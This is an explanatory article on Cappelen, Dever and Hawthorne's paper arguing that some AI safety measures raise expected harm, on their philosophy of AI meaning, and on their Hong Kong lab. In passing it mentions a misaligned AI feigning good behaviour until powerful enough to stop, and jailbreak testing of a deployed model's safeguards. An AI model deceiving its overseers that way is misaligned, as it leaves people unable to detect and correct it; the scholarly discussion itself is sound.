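# "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" and its authors' other work on AI: Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne

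## The three authors, their writings on AI and the Hong Kong lab

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" is a philosophy paper by Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne. They argue that some measures meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe could raise the expected harm from it. They reason that if an AI system is certain to fail at some point, a measure that delays the failure gives the system time to grow more powerful, and a more powerful system can be expected to do more damage when it fails. They posted the preprint in May 2024, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published the final version in 2025 (volume 182, pages 1933–1950).

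"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (the Climb paper) differs somewhat in subject from its authors' other work on AI. In that work, Cappelen and Dever have mostly asked whether the outputs of AI systems mean anything, what they mean if so, and whether the systems themselves have beliefs and goals. They came to those questions from the philosophy of language, where both had worked for more than twenty years.

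### The authors before AI

Cappelen, a Norwegian, took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1996 with a dissertation on words and quotation. He held posts at Oslo, St Andrews and Oxford before becoming Chair Professor of Philosophy at the University of Hong Kong in 2020. Cambridge University Press, in *About the Editor*, lists *Insensitive Semantics* (2005, with Ernie Lepore), *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) and *Fixing Language* (2018) among his most influential books. In the first, he and Lepore give context only a minimal role in fixing what sentences mean. In the second, he argues that philosophers rely on intuitions far less than they think. The third is about conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving the concepts people use.

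Dever is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin. He also studied at Berkeley, where he finished his doctorate in 1998 and shared two supervisors with Cappelen. Much of his own work concerns compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. He and Cappelen had published a paper together by 2001. In their first joint book, *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), they argue that words like "I" and "now", and the first-person perspective that goes with them, have no special importance for thought and action. That view could carry over to machines. If acting does not require a distinctive first-person point of view, then doubts about whether a machine has one are no reason to deny that it acts. They later wrote three textbooks on the philosophy of language: *Context and Communication* (2016), *Puzzles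 of Reference* (2018) and *Bad Language* (2019), the last of which covers lies, slurs and other harmful uses of words.

Hawthorne is English and held the Waynflete chair of metaphysical philosophy at Oxford from 2006 to 2015. He is best known for work in metaphysics and epistemology. In *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), he defended the view that whether a person knows something depends partly on that person's interests. He and Cappelen wrote *Relativism and Monadic Truth* (2009), on whether truth is relative, and edited *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophical Methodology* (2016) with Tamar Gendler. Dever contributed a chapter to the handbook, so all three had worked on one volume eight years before the Climb paper.

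That paper is closer to decision theory than to the philosophy of language, since it compares the expected results of providing a safety measure with those of withholding it. Dever and Hawthorne had some background in decision theory. Dever published on the two-envelope paradox, a puzzle about expected value, in 2008. Hawthorne (2026) criticises absolute prohibitions on killing in *Killing and Other Dastardly Deeds*, which his publisher, Princeton, places at the intersection of ethics and decision theory.

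Hawthorne is now at the University of Southern California (USC). USC Dornsife's *Faculty* (2025) lists him among the full-time staff as Provost Professor and holder of the Linda MacDonald Hilf Chair, and the author note for his 2026 book also places him there. The Climb preprint lists him at both USC and the Australian Catholic University, while the preprint of a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, lists only USC. The Australian university hired him from USC in 2019 for its new Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, as the blog Leiter Reports announced in "Several senior hires for the Australian Catholic University-Melbourne, including Hawthorne from USC". The institute's other recruits that year included Simon Goldstein, later his co-author on AI risk.

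### Content, metasemantics and externalism

Suppose a child says "Granny lives in Leeds". The *content* of her remark is what she is saying, that her grandmother lives in Leeds. Thoughts also have content, and perhaps the outputs of AI systems do too.

*Metasemantics* is the study of what makes a word, an output or a mental state have the content it has. Here the question is why "Leeds" stands for Leeds when this child says it. She has never been there, and if asked, she might say it is a big place with a railway station, which is true of hundreds of other towns.

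*Externalism* is the view that the answer lies partly outside her. She picked up the word from her parents, who picked it up from other people, and the chain of speakers leads back to the city. A second child, exactly like her on the inside, might grow up among people who use "Leeds" as the name of another town. When that child says "Granny lives in Leeds", she is talking about the other town. On an externalist account, history, environment and community help to determine content, so a complete inspection of the speaker's brain would not be enough to discover it. Philosophers call a supposed kind of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker "narrow content", and Hawthorne wrote a book about it with Juhani Yli-Vakkuri in 2018.

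Like many people who talk about Leeds, a language model has never been there. This suggests why two philosophers of language might think their subject could help us understand AI. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Cappelen and Dever's first book on AI uses the externalist tradition to model how humans and AI systems can understand each other.

### The writings on AI

Oxford University Press published that book, *Making AI Intelligible*, in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and Cappelen and Dever put the full text online in June 2024. The book is about meaning, and its index has a long entry for "content". The index lists eight pages on the explainability of AI but only two, pages 17 and 18, on existential risk. Hawthorne appears in the book once, in a footnote.

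The work on AI minds and the work on AI safety then developed side by side. In June 2023 Cappelen and Dever gave a talk in London, "ChatGPT Has Beliefs: Methodology and Arguments", which Cappelen lists on his web page *Philosophy of AI*. In March 2024, two months before the Climb preprint, he spoke to the American Philosophical Association on "AI Alignment and Safety". The London talk was an early presentation of the view that Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend at book length in *Going Whole Hog*, the "Whole Hog Thesis" that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They posted that manuscript on 18 April 2025. The website of the lab that Cappelen directs lists the book as under review at Oxford University Press on one page and as "forthcoming" on another, but neither page is dated.

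Cappelen and Dever have also written several shorter pieces. "AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics", for *The Oxford Handbook of Applied Philosophy of Language*, is about alien content, which an AI system might have but human language or thought cannot express. "Introspective Machines" is about whether large language models (LLMs) are better at self-reflection than humans. "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" is a chapter in *Communicating with AI* (2026), an open-access collection from Oxford University Press that Cappelen edited with his Hong Kong colleague Rachel Sterken. The bookseller Schweitzer announced the collection for about 29 September 2026. One of its sixteen chapters, "The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless" by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, flatly opposes the editors' side of the debate.

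Hawthorne's other paper on AI is "AI Survival Stories", written with Cappelen and Goldstein. They sort the ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI and use this classification to roughly estimate the probability that it will not. Löhr (2025) recounts in his editorial for the inaugural volume of *Philosophy of AI* that the paper opened the journal's first issue and drew four published commentaries, to which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in December 2025. They also posted *AI Survival Stories* (2026) on a preprint server the following January.

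| Work | Authors | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| *Making AI Intelligible* | Cappelen, Dever | Oxford University Press, 2021 |
| "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" | Cappelen, Dever, Hawthorne | Preprint May 2024; *Philosophical Studies*, 2025 |
| *Going Whole Hog* | Cappelen, Dever | Manuscript April 2025; book forthcoming |
| "AI Survival Stories" | Cappelen, Goldstein, Hawthorne | *Philosophy of AI*, June 2025; reply to critics December 2025 |
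| "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" | Cappelen, Dever | Chapter in *Communicating with AI*, due September 2026 |
| "AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics" | Cappelen, Dever | *The Oxford Handbook of Applied Philosophy of Language*; forthcoming on Cappelen's list |
| "Introspective Machines" | Cappelen, Dever | *Philosophical Perspectives*; forthcoming on Cappelen's list |

Cappelen is an author of everything in the table. Dever co-wrote all the work on meaning and minds, Hawthorne co-wrote only the two papers on risk, and the Climb paper is the only work by all three. Hawthorne has not co-written any defence of the Whole Hog Thesis or of the theory of AI content in the 2021 book, and writing about AI safety with people who accept these views doesn't show that he accepts them too.

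### The AI & Humanity Lab

Cappelen founded and directs the AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong, with a major grant from the university. The lab describes its subject as "the ways in which AI interacts with and transforms humanity", and its projects are interdisciplinary and based in philosophy.

The AI & Humanity Lab's *People* page lists Sterken, Goldstein, Nate Sharadin, Boris Babic and Brian Wong as principal investigators. Sterken is a philosopher of language, Babic works on the law and ethics of machine learning, especially in medicine, and Wong writes on authoritarian regimes and geopolitics.

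Only Goldstein names AI safety as a main research area. Before moving to Hong Kong, he worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and he co-authored a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems with the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. Sharadin studies how to evaluate what machine learning models can do and whether they are aligned with human values. The University of Hong Kong's *People* page for the lab's associated master's programme lists him as a philosophy fellow at the center. It lists Frank Hong as a research fellow at the center and a postdoctoral researcher with the lab, though the lab's own page no longer includes Hong among its members. Sterken's paper "Communicative Alignment and Representational Safety" approaches safety through language.

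Cappelen also directs the master's programme in AI, Ethics and Society. Its teachers come from the university's law faculty and business school as well as from philosophy, and one is the general counsel of a multinational corporation.

The lab's well-known visitors since 2024 include Seth Lazar and Kate Vredenburgh. Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, spent the winter of 2024–25 there. Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, came for ten weeks in early 2025, and by the end of that year she had published one of the four commentaries on "AI Survival Stories".

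The lab also co-hosts an annual summer school. The 2025 session, held with the University of London's Institute of Philosophy, ran in Paris from 30 June to 4 July. Speakers included Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and Henry Shevlin of Cambridge. After two years in Paris, the organisers chose Venice for 2026, with reasoning and agency in AI as the theme. The lab's *News* page lists other 2025 events, including a seminar on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and an April workshop in Beijing. At a later workshop in the same series, at Fudan University in Shanghai, Zheng Zhang of Amazon Web Services took a position close to the opposite of the lab director's, arguing that language models can explain algorithms they cannot carry out and that their fluency comes from memorisation and retrieval without genuine reasoning.

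In January 2026 the lab held the first workshop of "After Consciousness", a joint project with the Berggruen Institute in Beijing on AI consciousness and what it would mean for society. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, gave two talks in March, one on whether artificial agents can have free will. In April members of the lab supported a large conference on AI governance at the university. Cappelen also edits the Cambridge Elements series on AI and philosophy, for which Cambridge University Press plans forty short volumes.

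The Climb paper is connected to the AI & Humanity Lab through Cappelen. The lab lists it on its *Publications* page, together with *Making AI Intelligible* and "AI Survival Stories". But neither Dever nor Hawthorne appears among the lab's members, and on the preprint the three authors give only their universities as affiliations.

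## The argument that safety measures can make AI failure worse

Cappelen and colleagues begin with a rock climber. An onlooker watches her start up a cliff and is completely sure that she will fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks the onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so instead of falling about four feet and breaking a few bones, she would fall from a height that could kill her. The authors think the onlooker should obviously refuse, even though chalk is a safety device. They suspect that some AI safety measures are similar, in that they make an eventual failure worse without preventing it.

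### The four premises

In the simplest version of the argument, everything is certain: the fall, the greater damage from a higher fall, and the effect of the chalk. The authors think they could defend those assumptions, but they prefer a version that uses expected values. There may be spikes or pillows at the bottom of the cliff, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one. It is still worse on average. For AI, the premises of this "non-deterministic" version are roughly as follows:

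1. *Certain Failure*: a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting Worse*: the greater the AI's expected power at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: providing the safety measure raises the AI's expected power at its first failure.
4. *Common Decency*: we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

In footnote 7, the authors state Getting Worse more exactly, as the claim that ranking the available actions by expected power at first failure gives the same order as ranking them by expected badness. By Comparison, providing the safety measure raises expected power at first failure relative to withholding it. By Getting Worse, it therefore also makes the expected outcome worse, so by Common Decency, we shouldn't provide it.

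Those steps don't depend on Certain Failure, but it guarantees that there will be a first failure and makes Getting Worse easier to believe. If a measure had a good chance of preventing failure altogether, we might accept a worse failure in the cases where it didn't.

Some invented numbers show how high that chance would have to be. Suppose the harm equals the square of the system's power when it first fails. Without the safety measure, the system fails at power 2 and the harm is 4. With it, the system fails at power 5 and the harm is 25. Now suppose the measure also cuts the chance of any failure from 1 to *p*. The expected harm with the measure is then 25*p*, which is less than 4 only if *p* is below 16%. A measure that prevented failure four times out of five would still raise the expected harm from 4 to 5.

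By "failure" Cappelen and colleagues mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths or, in the climber's case, a fall to the ground that kills her. They say that other definitions would work too, though the choice is "delicate". They are right that it is delicate, because their definition doesn't count the fall from four feet as a failure. The climber survives that fall, so if she gets no chalk and gives up climbing afterwards, no failure ever occurs and Certain Failure is false. Counting any fall to the ground as a failure would fix the example. In the AI case, the definition shows how much we would have to accept, since the early failure that is supposed to spare us something worse would itself kill at least 10,000 people.

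The authors don't object to all safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't help scalpels become more dangerous over time, so Getting Worse and Comparison don't obviously apply to it. They say the same of maintenance checklists for aircraft, but add in a footnote that checklists may have helped to bring about larger aircraft, which kill more people when they crash. They answer that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash, though they would worry more if we were heading towards vehicles that carried millions. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety, where one accident might set off others.

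### Optimism

Optimists deny Certain Failure. To answer the argument, they need safety to improve faster than danger grows. Fewer disasters would not be enough, because the wait for the next one would be longer and, on the authors' assumptions, that would make it worse. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve that fast.

They call the first *Bottlenecking*. Every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a physical off switch, and this limits how reliable it can realistically be. Such a limit would matter because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the risk of failure never drops below 1% a year, the chance of avoiding failure is at most about 37% over a century and less than 1% over five centuries. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 81%. Optimists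 therefore need the risk to keep shrinking, and Bottlenecking is a reason to think it will level off.

The *Perfection Barrier* is the growing difficulty of getting closer to perfect safety. Similarly, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. A powerful system can do plenty of damage without such precision, by acting at random.

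Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use *Equilibrium Fluctuation* to answer optimists who hope that an AI's own growing abilities can be used to keep it safe. Even if the power to protect and the power to harm grow at the same rate, the balance between them will vary, and a brief imbalance late in the process could be catastrophic. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but the later Luthor first gets the upper hand, the worse the result.

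These considerations make perfect safety look unattainable, but safety doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. In the illustration above, it only has to bring the chance of failure below 16%. That threshold approaches zero if the possible harm is unlimited, and the authors suggest it may be, since an AI could torture people forever instead of killing them. They accept that if there is a limit, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal.

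Even then the threshold can be very low. Suppose that withholding safety measures leads to 10,000 deaths and that providing them leads, if the system fails, to the deaths of all eight billion people. Safety measures then reduce expected deaths only if they bring the chance of failure below 1 in 800,000. But this calculation leaves out what happens after the first disaster. People might carry on building AI, and a bigger disaster might follow.

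### Holism

Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they think we should look beyond it. Cappelen and colleagues discuss three versions of this reply.

One version of the reply is that a bad failure teaches us more than a mild one. A climber who breaks her ankle may change her methods, while one who gets a few bruises may not. The authors answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, the same reasoning makes it a bad idea on every climb. This answer is weak because it treats the climbs as independent, while the reply depends on one fall changing the next climb. Their better answer is that people and organisations may be too slow to apply what they learn. They also consider that a severe first failure might end all climbing forever when a mild one would not. They call this "somewhat naive" but admit they have no knock-down argument against it.

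Other Holists say that AI might do enough good before a final catastrophe to outweigh it, for example by curing terrible illnesses or preventing a nuclear disaster. The authors think this is too speculative, because each possible benefit can be matched with a possible harm. An AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. Yet they used the same kind of weighing to excuse aircraft checklists. The cases do differ, since we have long experience of air travel and none of superintelligence. Still, if overall benefits can justify a measure that makes the worst crash worse, then we can't judge AI safety measures by the size of the first failure alone.

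The last version concerns a "point of no return". A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. We should obviously save the village, and the authors agree. By analogy, if an AI catastrophe is coming whatever we do, we should prevent the smaller disasters that would come before it.

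Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be sure a final catastrophe is coming. A superintelligent AI might take no more interest in us than we take in ants. And if the town's fate is uncertain, the village's destruction might save the town by prompting it to improve its defences. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will bring the catastrophe sooner. This is slightly odd in an argument that safety is bad because it delays failure. The two effects are compatible, since extra funding could produce a more powerful system earlier, but they would need different evidence. The authors concede that this kind of case is complicated.

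They also seem to misdescribe how the village case affects their argument. They say that Holists reject Comparison, but the equivalent of Comparison is true in the village case, because saving the village makes the first attack larger. Getting Worse, as footnote 7 defines it, is the premise that fails, because the action with the larger first attack has the smaller total. (If we applied the 10,000-death definition here, the attack on the village wouldn't count as a failure.) The other Holists should reject Getting Worse too, since they accept that safety makes the first failure worse and disagree only about the overall result.

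In its exact form, Getting Worse is a claim about the whole future. To accept it, we must already have a view about later disasters, what people will learn from the first one, and the benefits of AI. The climber analogy makes the premise seem easier to accept than it is, because the story ends when she hits the ground, leaving no later events to consider.

### Mitigation

Mitigators accept that AI systems will fail and want to limit the damage, as a net would for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation. If we know that an AI will infect Alice with a dangerous virus tomorrow, we should develop an antiviral. But they doubt that mitigation will do much against a final catastrophe, for the reasons they gave against Optimism. Some damage, such as death, can't be undone, and repairing damage may be even harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in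 a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling the ripple takes extremely fine control.

This shows only that mitigation might not work. They argue that mitigation could also do harm, because it is likely to affect when failures happen. If it delays them, the original argument applies. If it leaves the average time of failure unchanged but makes very early and very late failures more likely, it can still increase the expected harm.

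In the squared-harm illustration, a failure that is certain to come at power 3 causes 9 units of harm. If failure is equally likely at power 1 or power 5, the average power is still 3, but the expected harm rises to (1 + 25) / 2 = 13, because failing at power 1 causes 8 units less harm than failing at power 3, while failing at power 5 causes 16 more.

The mathematics is right, but it is a problem for Getting Worse. These two situations have the same expected power at first failure but different expected harms, so expected power is not a reliable guide to expected harm. A safety measure can even raise expected power and still lower expected harm. Suppose that without the measure, failure is equally likely to come at power 1 or power 5, and that with it, failure is certain to come at 3.5. The measure raises the expected power at first failure from 3 to 3.5 but lowers the expected harm from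 13 to 12.25. A measure that made the power at failure more predictable might therefore leave us better off even if it couldn't prevent failure.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also consider attaching handles to the cliff. Handles make climbing easier, so the climber gets higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall. The authors concede that this could be "a great idea", because the expected injury is smaller even though the expected height is greater. Anyone who wants to use their argument in practice therefore has to know which AI safety measures are like chalk and which are like handles. They mostly leave that for later work, but they suggest that containment is a form of mitigation and that research on interpretable AI belongs with Optimism, and they note that real techniques often mix the strategies.

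### Objections from readers and critics

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised two quick objections to the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne. One reader asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. This objection is partly right. When the only options are providing a measure and withholding it, Comparison and the exact form of Getting Worse together amount to the claim that providing it makes things worse, so someone who doubted that claim would have no reason to grant both premises. But the argument breaks the claim into two parts that we can examine separately, and both are plausible in the climber's case.

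Another reader complained that the authors had missed the main safety measure people are calling for, which is to pause or halt AI development. This is a largely fair criticism of the paper's scope. A halt is like getting the climber to come down, and none of the three replies covers it. The authors mention the option of not building very powerful AI only in their conclusion, as a response for others to explore. But they add that their argument might support banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. So a supporter of a halt could accept the argument and use it against safety work that lets development continue.

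A temporary pause is a harder case. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level, and every month with a dangerous system in use carries some risk. Slowing down helps only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra months increase it. Unlike chalk, which delays the fall while the climber keeps going up, a pause delays the climb itself.

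*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also uses a climbing analogy, in which each day spent high up carries one danger and each stretch climbed carries another. Its model assumes that safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later AI system, so the model is not evidence that real safety research has this effect. If real safety research does have it, the second climb is safer than the first, and the authors can't answer the learning Holist by repeating their reasoning for each climb.

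Published replies to the paper are scarce. Its record in the University of Hong Kong's online repository, added in November 2025, lists no citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. In the closest thing to a reply, Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* (2025) responds to a related argument in "AI Survival Stories", that preventing accidents could make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a distant and uncertain goal.

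Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they want to use accidents to win support for a ban, not to cause or allow them. In their sense, people typically allow an accident when they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help. This defence would not work as well for the Climb paper, because we ordinarily expect AI developers to make their products safe. A developer who withheld a measure, knowing it would have prevented an early disaster, would be allowing the disaster in this sense. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think it "a bit desperate" to escape their argument by denying Common Decency, but the exception they have in mind is keeping a promise, and letting thousands of people die is a more serious matter.

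Sterri and Skjelbred also point out that there may be no warning accidents. A misaligned AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. That would undermine Comparison, because withholding safety measures would not bring about an early, smaller failure. The first failure would come from a very powerful system with or without them.

### Whether safety work leads to more powerful AI

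Comparison is partly an empirical claim, and some AI researchers find it plausible. A LessWrong commenter on the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues wrote that the alignment methods the commenter had proposed were open to this criticism. One common alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Sterri and Skjelbred note that such techniques have arguably been crucial to making AI reliable enough to sell.

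Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), reached a similar but narrower conclusion without assuming that failure is certain. Company leaders and governments can easily understand some safety problems, and are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until those are solved. Solving them therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't see. On this view, work on those other problems is still valuable, especially if it makes them easier to see. One commenter doubted that leaders would wait even for the obvious problems to be solved. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler".

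*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model in which weak safety rules can backfire if they apply only to the firms that adapt a general-purpose AI for particular uses. In the same model, suitable standards for both those firms and the AI's creator improve safety and performance together. Comparison would lead us to expect the better performance, but the system is also safer.

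A clearer example comes from 2026. In April, Anthropic gave only a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview, and said it hoped to release models of that level to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It released one, Claude Fable 5, in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Here better safeguards did lead to the public release of a more powerful AI.

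But these safeguards are at least partly like handles. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, so the public can't fully use its most dangerous abilities. The safeguards are also imperfect. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak (a general way around the safeguards), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely, which broadly fits the Perfection Barrier.

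By November the companies were holding back stronger models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described models that the two companies had struggled to make safe enough for the public. Some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. These accounts suggest that better safety techniques would lead to the release of more powerful AI, as Comparison implies. But the companies had already built these models without such techniques, so a lack of safety work had kept some powerful AI from the public without keeping AI weak. The models could still fail inside the companies, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic did delay the initial training of one recent model to allow for more security.

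## How the outputs of AI systems get their meaning

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a woman called Lucie who applies for a mortgage on her bank's website, giving her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. Within a few minutes the bank turns her down because her credit score is 550, which is very poor. No human has looked at her application. The score came from a neural network called SmartCredit. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Most of the book concerns one of Lucie's questions, which is what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness and not just a number on a screen.

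With some programs, we could find out how the output gets its meaning by reading the code. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a short program that prints "5009 is a prime number" after trying every whole number from 2 to 5008 and finding that none divides 5009 evenly. Being prime means having no such divisor, so the calculation explains why the output means what it does.

SmartCredit's calculation doesn't help in this way. The network has ten layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 connections between them, and it starts from a list of about 100,000 numbers describing Lucie. The bank can tell her that one of these is her number of Twitter followers, but it can't tell her what an output of 13,483 from a unit in the middle of the network means. The full arithmetic would show only how her data led to 550. With different training data, the same initial network could have become a program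 for guessing people's politics or favourite films.

### Looking outside the system

Cappelen and Dever compare this search to looking for the value of a banknote inside the banknote. We could examine its atoms, molecules and threads without finding what makes it valuable, because that depends on how people use it. They think content is similar, so they take the externalist approach to AI. A human brain is also a complicated network, and we don't find out what people mean by inspecting their neurons.

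But philosophers developed their externalist theories by thinking about humans. An externalist might say that a man's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors lived among dangerous snakes and benefited from recognising them. This explanation doesn't directly apply to SmartCredit, which has no ancestors.

Their remedy is *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means removing the merely human details from a theory and keeping the underlying pattern. A theory with too much removed, such as "content depends on some relation to the outside world", would apply to every case but be too general to explain any of them. They call the right level of generality the "abstractive sweet spot".

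There are usually several ways to abstract, so they also need a way to choose, and they adapt one from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He proposes that we interpret people so as to maximise their knowledge, rather than the number of their beliefs that are true. Suppose Alex, who believes he can read character from faces, looks at Bea and judges that she has three traits. She has none of them, but by coincidence Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. If we maximised true beliefs, we would have to say, absurdly, that by "she" Alex means Ceres. But his beliefs about Ceres would be true only by luck, so they wouldn't be knowledge, whereas he does know that Bea is in front of him. If we maximise knowledge, then, "she" refers to Bea.

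Cappelen and Dever revise the principle of knowledge maximization so that it concerns the interpreters' knowledge. We use AI systems to find things out, so they prefer the theory of AI content on which we come to know the most. They offer this principle of interpreter-centred knowledge maximization as a starting point and encourage readers to try others.

### A worked example: "high risk"

To apply the theory, they treat SmartCredit's output as the statement that Lucie is high risk and explain each part separately. For the predicate "high risk", they begin with Saul Kripke's account of reference, in which a chain of speakers connects a word to the world, as with the child who talks about Leeds. The chain starts when someone names a thing, and each later speaker intends to use the word as others do. SmartCredit has never pointed at or named anything, and it has no intention to use words as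 others do, so Kripke's account doesn't apply to it directly.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, training takes the place of the naming ceremony. Programmers give the network old cases that they have labelled "high risk" or "low risk", compare its answers with the labels, and adjust the connections to improve the match. After enough rounds, its outputs are about high risk because the programmers trained it to match that property.

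This is plausible in outline, but the details are difficult. Suppose a programmer, Pat, wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as "high risk" when they repaid their loans. Did Pat train the network on the property of being high risk, or on the property of being high risk or one of A, B and C? It is the second if we go by what the labelled cases have in common, and the first if we go by what Pat intended. But Pat may have made up some borrowers to get more data, and there is no independent fact about whether fictional people are high risk. In that case, perhaps the network learned to detect people who Pat *thinks* would be high risk.

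The method of scoring also matters. Suppose a borrower is high risk, but SmartCredit estimates the probability of this at only 1%. The Brier score, which squares the errors, gives a penalty of 1.96, and log-loss, which uses the logarithm of the probability, gives 2. If the estimate falls to 0.1%, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, but the log-loss penalty rises by half, to 3. Training with log-loss therefore does more to discourage confident mistakes.

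Now suppose that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. Cappelen and Dever suggest that on a theory built around the Brier score, its output might mean "high risk", while on one built around log-loss, it might mean "high risk or a bitcoin speculator". (They describe SmartCredit as making mistakes about speculators in both directions. The broader reading fits better only if it mostly flags safe speculators as risky.)

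Knowledge maximization is supposed to settle which theory to use. If many of a bank's customers speculate in bitcoin, reading the output as "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" may give us more knowledge than reading it as "high risk", because it makes more of the outputs true. But if the bank is deciding whether to lend to Lucie, who doesn't speculate, the narrower reading is more useful, because being high risk is a good reason to refuse her and being "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" is not. The same output from identical copies of SmartCredit could therefore mean different things at two banks.

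Cappelen and Dever accept that what a system's outputs are about can depend on the interpreter's aims. But this makes it easy to interpret the outputs too generously. On the broader reading, some of SmartCredit's mistakes count as true, but a bank learns nothing more about who will repay.

They treat the rest of the sentence more briefly. SmartCredit may not use the name "Lucie", only a large file of data. Following Gareth Evans, they suggest that the file is about whoever is the dominant source of the information in it, even if much of that information is false. (Their statement mentions only information given in training, which can't be quite right, because Lucie's data arrives when she applies.) To say that Lucie *is* high risk, the system must also combine the two, not just refer to each. They suggest that some state of the system does this because it has the function of producing judgements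 that guide action. That function might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for an AI, or from the goals of the humans and the AI together, and they don't choose between these.

None of this explains why Lucie is high risk, as Cappelen and Dever admit. They think it is a first step, because SmartCredit's output must mean something before anyone can ask for the reason behind it.

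### The bank's loan program

In the last chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, a programmer trains a network on thousands of past loans to predict which applicants will default. At first, its "yes" means that a loan is safe from default. The programmer then realises that lending to a bad customer can lose much more than the interest lost by turning away a good one, and starts to train the network on how much money each mistake costs. The network may now make more errors about default but fewer expensive ones. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the extra errors aren't really mistakes, because "yes" has come to mean that the loan is safe from *costly* default.

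The programmer has more ideas of this kind but isn't a financial expert and worries about measuring the wrong things. So the programmer lets the network learn from the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise sharply. The chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application, and the programmer doesn't know.

One possible answer is that the program looks for loans that will improve the bank's financial health. Cappelen and Dever reply that if a human adviser told us this, we would think he was holding something back. Improving the bank's health is his goal, and we wanted to know which features of an application he uses to achieve it. The answer also assumes that we know what the program's score measures, and we might not if the program could revise its own scoring method.

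Cappelen and Dever find this disturbing because the makers no longer know what the program's "yes" means and have let the program determine what to test for. They say that if we let such systems run large parts of our lives, there may be no reason to expect that we ought to follow their advice. This claim is a little too strong for their own example, since the profits are some reason to expect that the advice is good for the bank, though not that it is good for Lucie or that it will stay good when conditions change.

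Cappelen and Dever used the story in 2021 to argue for better theories of interpretation. It could easily begin an argument about losing control of AI, but they list existential risk among the topics the book is not about.

Cappelen and Dever also conclude that trying to explain AI by investigating its network's computational structure is "bound to fail". People have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about their neurons, which shows that such knowledge isn't necessary to explain a decision, but not that it is useless. It might be very useful if we suspected that the explanation was false. If Cappelen and Dever were right, though, much research on interpretable AI would be misdirected, and the Optimists in the Climb paper would have one less reason for hope.

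### Alien content

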